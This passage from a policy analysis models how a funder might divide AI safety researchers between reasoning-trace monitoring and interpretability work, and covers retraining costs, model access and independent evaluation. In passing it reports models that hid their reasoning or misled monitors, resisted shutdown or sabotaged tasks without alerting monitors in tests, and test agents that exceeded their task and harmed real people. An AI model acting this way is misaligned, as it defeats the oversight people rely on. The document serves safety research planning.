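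Concern about monitoring also contributed to OpenAI's decisions to avoid grading reasoning traces and to hide them from customers. Hiding them has a drawback, since customers may prefer to see the reasoning. But OpenAI made these decisions when it built its first reasoning models, before most of the research on monitorability was published, so they are better evidence for the influence of safety arguments inside a company than for the influence of outside research.

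Evidence about architecture is much weaker. There is no well-documented public case of a leading developer giving up a cheaper or more capable design because it would make reasoning harder to read. OpenAI has kept Astra's depth modest, but outsiders can't tell whether that was for safety or because deeper loops were hard to train. The reported use of recurrent depth came only months after the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning, which suggests that advice alone has little effect.

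Suppose ten researchers have a 30% chance of producing a method that works, leading developers have a 30% chance of adopting it, and adoption would raise the chance of the legible future by 25 points. The expected rise, Δp, is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 25, or about 2.3 points. If the chance of adoption is 10%, Δp falls to 0.75 points, and D would have to be about 179 to justify moving ten people.

A smaller team is easier to justify if the first few people achieve the most. If the increase in probability is proportional to the square root of the team's size, and ten people would raise the probability by 2 points, four would raise it by about 1.3. Moving four people reduces research output by only 0.5 points, so the funder needs a D of about 38 instead of 64.

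## How fast can researchers and tools be moved?

A funder that could move researchers between traces and internals within a week would need little protection against a wrong forecast, because it could put nearly everyone where they were most useful and move them when the evidence changed. If a move takes a year, some researchers have to start learning the other field before the evidence arrives. In the invented example with 100 researchers, good information was worth much more when more of them could move in response, but the number who could move was an assumption.

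### The parts of a move

A researcher who switches from reasoning traces to model internals has to finish their current project, get access to a model's activations, write or adapt software, collect labelled examples and learn what the methods can show. The times below are rough judgements and assume the researcher already programs and works with language models.

| Part of the move | Quick case | Slow case |
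|---|---|---|
| Ending current work | No wait, if a project is just finishing | Up to two years, for a new grant |
| Model access | A day, for an open-weight model | Several months, for a company's unreleased model |
| Software | A few days, to record activations from short answers | Three to six months, to do so across long agent runs |
| Labels | A few days, if a language model can do the labelling | Two or three months, if people must check every case |
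| Methods | A few weeks, to fit a probe | Six months to a year, to judge what its score means |

A move can take less time than the sum of its steps, because some of the work can happen in parallel. Suppose a researcher spends three months finishing a project, then two months getting access to a model, then six months learning to interpret results, while a colleague prepares the software and labels. The move takes 11 months, and better software wouldn't shorten it.

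Retraining a probe on a new model is quick. Suppose an engineer has 5,000 labelled episodes of 2,000 tokens each, and the model performs 100 billion multiplications and as many additions per token. Recording the activations takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than an hour and a half on a chip that does 400 trillion a second. Fitting the probe takes much less time. Producing new labels is slower. If a person needs five minutes to check an episode, 3,000 episodes take 250 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. A language model could label them in a day, but it may miss the cases that matter most.

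Anyone can record activations from an open-weight model, but outsiders need an agreement to do so with a leading company's own models. With Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced stricter isolation of the company's systems and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. These precautions are sensible, but they may make such agreements harder to get. Recording activations requires running the model, whereas a company can send a researcher a reasoning trace as a text file.

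Software that uses internals to influence training would take much longer to build than software that runs a probe, because it would require significant changes to a developer's usual training systems. Google DeepMind therefore expects that such a method would need to be very successful before anyone used it in production.

Learning to judge results probably takes longest. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether one sentence in a trace affected the answer. When the model rewrites the rest of the trace from that point, it often takes a completely different path, and when the researcher edits the sentence, the model has to continue from text it would never have written. A newcomer can run either experiment within days but may need months to learn when the result is meaningful. Experienced teams make mistakes too, as OpenAI did when it first scored its sandbagging test.

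Funders have most control over how existing commitments end. If 100 researchers hold two-year grants with evenly spread end dates, about four become available each month, so moving 20 takes about five months. Shorter grants would free researchers sooner but discourage difficult projects.

### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on persuading scientists to change topic comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on specific topics, typically setting aside $2 million to $3 million for each. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how scientists weigh money against working on familiar topics.

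For each call, he measured how similar the topic was to a scientist's earlier publications, then modelled the decision to apply, allowing for the number of likely competitors. The similarity of documents a and b is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) · w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) · √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is how often topic j occurs in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) depends on how often document x uses it. Rare topics count for more, so if λ is the same throughout, sharing a topic with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 adds 100 times as much as sharing one with a frequency of 1 in 100.

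Changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation on this measure takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The economics blog post *The elasticity of science* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) quotes an earlier draft that put the required increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, and a trial in monkeys of a DNA vaccine against an HIV-related monkey virus would be one standard deviation further away.

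Familiarity matters most at the top of the scale. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity affects the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Funding also affects the decision, but much less.

If each further standard deviation also required four times the money, a change of two would require 16 times as much. Moving trace researchers to internals would probably be easier than these results suggest, because both groups use programming tools and rented chips, whereas a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. NIH applicants also had to compete for the money, so an offer of guaranteed funding should be more attractive. And a funder who wants to move 20 people out of 100 can start with the 20 most willing.

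Researchers' preferences are a bigger obstacle than equipment. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Many people chose interpretability because they wanted to understand neural networks, and money may not make them want to read transcripts instead.

Moving people in small steps can reduce the cost. A trace researcher could first add recorded activations to test episodes they already use, then fit probes to those activations, and only later take on questions about how the model works. Each step brings the next one closer to their past work. The grant money may also attract more productive researchers. Myers found that scientists who pursued the targeted grants appeared to be more productive, and this gain may more than cover the additional cost.

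### How much worse is the work after a move?

*The pivot penalty in research* (2025) measured how far each new work departed from its authors' earlier research and found that impact falls as the distance grows. A reviewer for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes evaluations of research, praised the data and the method's broad applicability but thought the study hadn't explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

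If work in an unfamiliar area takes longer to gain recognition, low early impact could make a useful move look like a failure. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a monitor catches misbehaviour. The pattern is still a good reason to expect some loss when researchers move between traces and internals, but the loss is probably smaller than when they move between sciences, because trace and internals researchers study the same models.

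Part of the penalty appears before someone has a reputation or professional network to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants from another discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline reduced the admissions penalty by roughly three quarters, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, and applicants who can get such a letter may already be better prepared. Even so, pairing each person who moves with an experienced colleague takes few resources and is worth trying.

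The pandemic showed that many scientists can move quickly in an emergency. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, about a third of those surveyed said they had worked on COVID-19 in 2020. These scientists published and submitted about as many papers, and started about as many projects, as before the pandemic. But those counts don't measure the quality of the work, and these scientists had chosen to move. A sudden shift to latent reasoning would be less visible to most researchers and wouldn't bring comparable emergency funding.

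Suppose a researcher produces one point a month on traces and could produce 1.5 on internals after six months of learning, producing nothing in the meantime. Their total output would catch up with what they would have produced on traces 18 months after the move. If a pivot penalty of 20% lowers the later output to 1.2 points a month, catching up takes 36 months, which is longer than the planning period. With the same penalty but only two months of learning, it takes 12. Reducing the learning time can therefore determine whether a move is worthwhile.

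### Three changes of direction in alignment

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and gave that work lower priority. By the end of the year it had published a study of whether models that sometimes resist being shut down are protecting themselves or have misunderstood their instructions. Google DeepMind calls this an initial attempt at its new aim of finding out why a model misbehaved. The two publications were at most about nine months apart, but the change of direction may have taken longer, since the team probably had doubts about sparse autoencoders before it published the negative results.

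This was close to a best case, because the researchers kept their employer, their access to models and many of their tools. During the change, the team supervised some work that involved rerunning parts of written traces instead of reading activations. Interpretability researchers can therefore do useful trace research without much retraining. Moving the other way should take longer, because trace research doesn't teach people to interpret activations.

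Trace monitoring also produced results quickly, because existing language models could serve as monitors. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and within ten months the joint paper by Korbak and colleagues cited monitors that had caught agents planning to cheat. People at OpenAI had a head start because the company didn't show customers the raw traces.

Dependable measurement took much longer. OpenAI published its main suite of monitorability tests in December 2025, 15 months after o1-preview, and the corrected scoring method in April 2026, four months later. A funder that moved people to trace research in late 2024 might have had a working monitor by mid-2025, but wouldn't have had a good way to compare its results across models for at least another six months.

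OpenAI's response to Astra is still incomplete. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said the model's lower monitorability underlined the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. At the same time, it extended misalignment monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools. It could do this at launch because it already had a similar system for internal use, although the extra computing was expensive.

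The shift towards studying activations has been slower. OpenAI didn't arrange for Goodfire's interpretability researchers to come until November, and Pachocki has reported no results from the company's work on monitors that read model internals. Agreeing on who would come took two months, so a replacement for trace monitoring is unlikely within one or two model releases.

### Could AI agents provide the flexibility?

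AI research agents could make it matter less that people are slow to retrain. A developer can move the same agents from transcripts to activations within a day, and they have no grant-funded projects to finish first. Google DeepMind already uses language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. It is also interested in agents that use interpretability tools to investigate suspicious actions. Such agents would be expensive to run but still cheaper than human investigators.

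Agents should help most with software and labels, but these often aren't what delays a move. In the 11-month example, a colleague had prepared both before the researcher finished learning. If an agent acted as a tutor and ran practice experiments, it might cut the learning from six months to four, and the whole move from 11 to nine. It couldn't end a grant early or give an outsider access to a closed model.

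Judgement remains a problem when agents do the research themselves, as METR's investigators found with the AI analysts they used after the attack on Hugging Face. The same problem would arise if a developer used a model to build the probe that will monitor that model. A person who understands probes has to design tests the agent can't fake.

Agents make a small group of experts more valuable. If each of 15 internals specialists could reliably supervise agents doing the work of two more people, the group would do as much work as 45 people. If nobody in the group could tell a good result from a bad one, adding agents would only produce more results that the group couldn't trust.

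Arb Research lists dates that company leaders have given for fully automated AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035. If the early dates are right, switching could become much faster during 2027 and 2028. A plan for those years shouldn't depend on the early dates, but it would be sensible to spend some money now on learning which research tasks agents can do.

### Release intervals and a standing minimum

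OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September, GPT-6 Astra, or about one new model every two months. Researchers can easily retrain a probe in that time, but building a new set of human-checked labels may take the full two months. At this pace, a person who needs six months to a year to learn a field will see three to six releases while learning it.

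Most model releases don't require researchers to change fields. The two releases that most changed where researchers should look for evidence, the first reasoning models and Astra, came two years apart. But nobody could have known for certain in advance how long that interval would be, and funders don't have time to hire and train a team between learning about a new design and needing it tested.

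The smallest group worth keeping depends on how fast it could grow. Suppose each experienced researcher can train one newcomer at a time, newcomers can then train others, and the funder can release people from other work as needed. If training takes six months, the group doubles every six months, so the funder needs 15 people working on internals when a latent design appears to have 60 a year later. The funder needs only about four if training takes three months, and 30 if training takes a year.

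A reasonable guess is that moving researchers takes six months for internals and three for traces, where newcomers can read the evidence immediately. These estimates support always keeping at least about 15 of the 100 researchers on internals and five on traces. Both groups should regularly test their tools on new models, because people who only follow the literature won't learn which tools have stopped working.

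In the invented example, these minimums reduce output very little. A funder certain of the legible future would lose only 0.09 points by keeping 15 people on internals instead of the best number, 10, and one certain of the latent future would lose 0.05 by keeping five on traces instead of three. But if reasoning turned latent, having 15 people already on internals would yield about 4 points in the first six months, compared with 1.25 if everyone had been on traces. It would yield about 3.2 even if the 15 spent half their time training newcomers.

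The funder following the central odds has 46 people on traces and 54 on internals, well above both minimums. Slow retraining is a reason to change the plan mainly for a funder who would otherwise leave one field almost empty, such as the one who thought the two kinds of work were substitutes and wanted 99 people on traces. Training time is the least certain number in the calculation. A funder could measure it by moving a few people now and recording how long each takes to produce a result that an experienced colleague trusts.

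## Who should do which work

A funder has fewer people to retrain if it gives each job to someone who can already do it. Doing the job requires access as well as skill. Many researchers know how to read a trace or fit a probe but can't get the traces or activations of the models they most want to study, because the companies that build those models control access to them.

### What each party can reach

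Frontier laboratories, which build the leading models, can examine their own systems at every stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company tests monitorability during training and before deployment, and it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses. It uses both probes and trace reviewers for this (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*).

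Laboratories can also build tests that nobody else could. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. For a separate sabotage test, it took employees' unfinished Codex conversations, built isolated copies of the company services involved, and told the model to sabotage them without alerting the monitors.

Outsiders without a special agreement get the same access as customers, which at OpenAI doesn't include raw traces. Competitors could train on raw traces, and Davies and Bearman note that traces also sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. They therefore want companies to share traces only with qualified outsiders.

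Companies have already shared internal models and raw traces with METR, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may grant access to raw traces when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share highly relevant information about a model's architecture with outside evaluators, but warns that such information could easily leak.

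In the table, entries that name no arrangement are inferences from who holds the models.

| | Frontier laboratories | Government institutes | Independent evaluators | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | All of their own | Some, by voluntary agreement (UK AISI assessed Astra's) | Some, by contract (METR's pilot and its Hugging Face investigation) | Open-weight models; at best summaries for closed ones |
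| Activations | All of their own | Open-weight models; closed ones only if a developer agrees | The same (Goodfire has an agreement with OpenAI) | Open-weight models |
| Weights | Their own | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models |
| Training runs | Can test and change them | Can test some models before release | Can examine records that a developer shares | Small runs of their own |
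| Deployment logs | Their own products' | Only what a developer shares | Only what a developer shares | Almost none |
| Compute | By far the most | Public budgets | Grants, or a developer's own machines | Grants and rented chips |
| Legal authority | Control the release of their own models | The UK institute relies on voluntary access | Only what a contract gives them | None |

The UK institute's work on Astra shows the limits of voluntary access. The institute ran four tests, covering mathematics without written reasoning, control over the trace, legibility, and how often reasoning summaries were available. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it also noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra gets past monitors in practice. The institute had also planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor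 its own cyber tests, so missing summaries could weaken its safeguards too.

Voluntary access can also end for political reasons. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. In September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By October, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models.

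In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to contribute to industry standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements, so it isn't asking for the power to demand access. Californian legislators have imposed some duties through SB 53, a frontier AI law that Arb Research lists among the legal obligations of all five large companies it compares.

Outside evaluators also need good security. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most evaluations by 1 October. A developer deciding whether to share an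 unreleased model has reason to ask about such incidents.

### An invented case of comparative advantage

In an invented example, a laboratory researcher can produce 10 units of trace work or 8 units of internals work in a year, and an academic can produce 2 units of trace work or 4 of internals work. If each splits the year evenly between the two kinds of work, together they produce 5 + 1 = 6 units of trace work and 4 + 2 = 6 units of internals work.

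If the academic does only internals work and the laboratory researcher spends 60% of the year on traces and the rest on internals, the pair still produces 6 units of trace work, but their internals work rises to 3.2 + 4 = 7.2 units. Specialising gains them 1.2 units, even though the laboratory researcher is better at both jobs.

The gain comes from what each person gives up. A unit of trace work costs the laboratory researcher 0.8 units of internals work, and it costs the academic 2. In general, the academic should work on internals if

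academic's internals output / academic's trace output > laboratory researcher's internals output / laboratory researcher's trace output

which here is 4/2 > 8/10.

A large advantage in computing power doesn't change this. According to Inc. Russia's account of a letter from the UK institute's leaders to the prime minister, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. If agents tripled the laboratory researcher's output in both fields, specialising would still gain 1.2 units, though this would be a smaller share of the total.

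Access can change the answer, because it may affect one of the academic's jobs more than the other.

| The academic's situation | Academic's yearly output, traces or internals | Pair's output with even splits, traces and internals | Pair's output after specialising | What the academic should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 2 or 4 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 7.2 | Internals |
| Only summaries of traces | 0.5 or 4 | 5.25 and 6 | 5.25 and 7.8 | Internals |
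| Half the value of internals work carries over to the laboratory's model | 2 or 2 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5.2 | Internals |
| A quarter of it carries over | 2 or 1 | 6 and 4.5 | 6 and 4.8 | Traces |

Hiding raw traces gives academics more reason to work on internals, because it makes studying traces a worse option. A gap between model generations can have the opposite effect. An academic who can't get the laboratory's latest model has to study an older open-weight one, and a trace-reading prompt may work equally well on both while a probe may not. In this example, the academic should switch to traces if less than 40% of the value of internals work carries over to the newer model.

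Giving a researcher full access to a model can help more than hiring another researcher. In the last row, giving the academic full access to the laboratory's model would add 2.4 units of internals work without reducing trace work. Hiring a second academic with the same restrictions would add only 1.6, by freeing the laboratory researcher from some trace work. A funder could therefore achieve more by paying for secure facilities and legal agreements than by funding another grant for work on older models.

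### How neglected is each field?

Comparative advantage helps decide who should do a job, but the number of people needed also depends on how many already do it. The best recent figures cover technical AI safety as a whole. Among the five companies in Arb Research's 2025 review, safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and less than 1% at the one with the smallest. The review estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on "iterative alignment" (improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its training) and that 10 to 50 work on removing dangerous knowledge or abilities from models.

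Under logarithmic returns, even the narrower range leaves a fivefold uncertainty about what one more researcher is worth.

Team names and titles give less direct evidence of how companies divide work between traces and internals. The review lists a team called "interpretability" at each of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no team named after trace monitoring. Of the 14 Google DeepMind outputs in the review, two have titles about chains of thought and at least four are about model internals.

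This suggests that internals work gets more attention, but team names and titles are a poor way to count people. Teams with names such as "control" and "safety oversight" do much of the trace research, and a company that reads traces to protect its products may never publish the work. Attention has probably shifted since Astra's release.

Public funding figures are also hard to divide between traces and internals. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project had chosen its first 60 projects and that total funding had reached £27 million, but that total doesn't show the split. It would average £450,000 per project if the first 60 received all of it. Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion in 2024, almost 50 times the Alignment Project's total, and that figure excludes most of its computing costs.

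Arb Research warns that its reviewers aren't specialists in most of these fields, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The staff shares also leave out AI agents, which matter more now that one researcher can direct agents to do several days' work in a day.

Better counts of the researchers working elsewhere could change a funder's plan considerably. Under the central odds, the invented funder wanted about 46% of all researchers on traces. Suppose 40 people elsewhere already work on traces. If another 40 work on internals, the funder should assign 43 of its 100 researchers to traces and 57 to internals. If 120 work on internals, it should assign about 80 to traces and 20 to internals. A funder that planned for 40 when the true number was 120 would lose about 0.5 points, more than twice what the original funder lost by misjudging the chance of the legible future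 by 0.1.

A total for a whole field can also hide a shortage within it, such as interpretability's neglect of reasoning models. Funders should therefore ask applicants who else is working on their particular question instead of relying on totals for "traces" and "internals".

### Are open-weight models close enough?

If academics work mainly on open-weight models, their results matter only if they carry over to the closed models that could do the most harm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

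The gap is longer by the time research is finished. If an academic starts a six-month project on an open-weight model that is five months behind the best closed models, that model will be about 11 months behind by the end. At OpenAI's recent pace, that is five or six releases.

Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, as the UK institute's leaders warned in their letter. If a company keeps a model internal for three months, the academic's results will be about 14 months behind the models its staff are using.

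Some of the most important evidence may come from models that AI companies use internally. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. We can't tell from anonymous accounts how common this is, but outsiders can't check those accounts by studying an open-weight model.

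A gap in capability is also weak evidence of how a model reasons. Two models may solve the same cyber tasks but differ in architecture, how much they can do without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control their traces. This control increased so sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra that an open-weight model as capable as Sol would have been a poor guide to Astra, however short the delay.

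Open-weight models are therefore close enough to the latest closed models for developing methods, but not for estimating how monitorable those closed models are. A procedure for training probes, a way to correct for lucky guesses or an environment that tempts agents to sabotage their work can still be useful on a model 11 months newer, but a particular probe's miss rate probably won't carry over. Academics should release code and test cases that laboratories can run on their own models to get up-to-date figures.

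Academics can also do some research on closed models without special access. Davies and Bearman point to Harry Mayne and colleagues, who worked from outside the companies to test how faithful 18 frontier models' explanations were.

### Measuring a model and being believed

A laboratory is best placed to measure its own model, but outsiders have good reason to doubt the result because the laboratory can choose which tests to run, improve its monitor until it passes them, and decide what to publish. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and rated all three "partial" on outside access, legibility, faithfulness and detection of harmful behaviour. They gave full marks only for reporting how much traces help monitors. Most of the published results came from the companies' private tests and settings, so outsiders would struggle to reproduce them.

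An invented example shows how a less accurate test can be more persuasive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's monitor is good. The table shows how likely each tester is to report that the monitor is good, and how the reader's estimate should change.

| Tester | Reports "good" if the monitor is good | Reports "good" if it is bad | Estimate after "good" | Estimate after "bad" |
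|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 95% | 50% | 82% | 19% |
| An outsider with limited access | 80% | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| An independent evaluator inside the company | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |

The outsider makes more mistakes when the monitor is good, but its favorable reports are still more convincing than the company's, because the company would often report success even if the monitor were bad. Unfavorable reports are more convincing when they come from the company, so OpenAI's admission that Astra had become harder to monitor is strong evidence. Independent checks are most valuable when a company reports that its safeguards work.

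Evaluators inside a company can combine good access with independence, but only if they control what they test and publish. METR lacked full control in its Hugging Face investigation, whose terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income, or needs its permission for the next project, has a reason to soften its criticism. A funder could reduce this pressure by paying evaluators directly.

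Independent testers have already examined companies' monitoring systems as well as their models. METR has attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and the UK institute has a team that does similar work on several companies' monitors. Davies and Bearman note that such exercises have revealed gaps in what monitors cover. These tests can find problems that don't show up in a company's own scores, such as an excellent monitor that never receives some of the agents' activity.

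### A division of labour

Laboratories should do most of the work on reasoning traces from unreleased models, because only they can test a model every few days during training and change the training if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. They should also record activations from the same test episodes, so that outside researchers with permission can compare a probe with the trace monitor without waiting for a new experiment.

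Academics should work mainly on methods for studying internals, using open-weight models. They are also well placed to build shared test environments and train small models that differ only in architecture, since neither requires a company's secrets. If these methods for studying internals stop working on leading models, some academics should switch to studying reasoning traces or spend part of the year at an AI lab.

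Government institutes are useful for comparing companies' models, because a developer can track its own models but usually can't run the same private tests on a competitor's unreleased ones. Taylor and colleagues used the UK institute's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. An institute can also keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

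Independent evaluators should spend most of their time inside companies, checking claims that outsiders can't test, such as how much of an agent's activity the monitors cover and whether a new design allows more hidden reasoning. To check claims about design, they could use the employee interviews that Redwood Research proposes, along with a way for staff to report false statements.

Grantmakers have little influence over how laboratories assign their own staff, so most grant money should go to outside work on model internals, shared tests and independent checks, even if trace research deserves almost half of the total effort. This would be a mistake if laboratories were cutting their trace research, so grantmakers should ask them how many people they assign to it.

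### Leaving trace work to the companies

Under this plan, the companies would do most of the research on trace monitoring, the safeguard they currently rely on most, even though they have the strongest reasons to overlook its failures. Outsiders who spent several years on internals might lose the skill to judge a trace monitor, and companies could then cite that as a reason not to share their traces. The argument from comparative advantage is based on access being fixed, but companies choose how much access to give, and governments could require more.

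This is a serious objection because the gain from specialising may be small compared with the harm from an unreliable monitor that everyone trusts. It justifies changing the plan, but not having everyone split their time evenly. In the example with full access, suppose the academic spends a quarter of the year testing the laboratory's trace monitors and the rest on internals. If that testing counts as trace work, the pair produces 6 units of trace work and 6.6 of internals work.

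The academic's checks therefore reduce the total by 0.6 units, half the gain from full specialisation. That loss would be worthwhile if the checks had even a modest chance of exposing a bad monitor before a company relied on it. The checks would also keep some outsiders in practice, so that an institute or court could find someone qualified to examine a company's traces after an incident.
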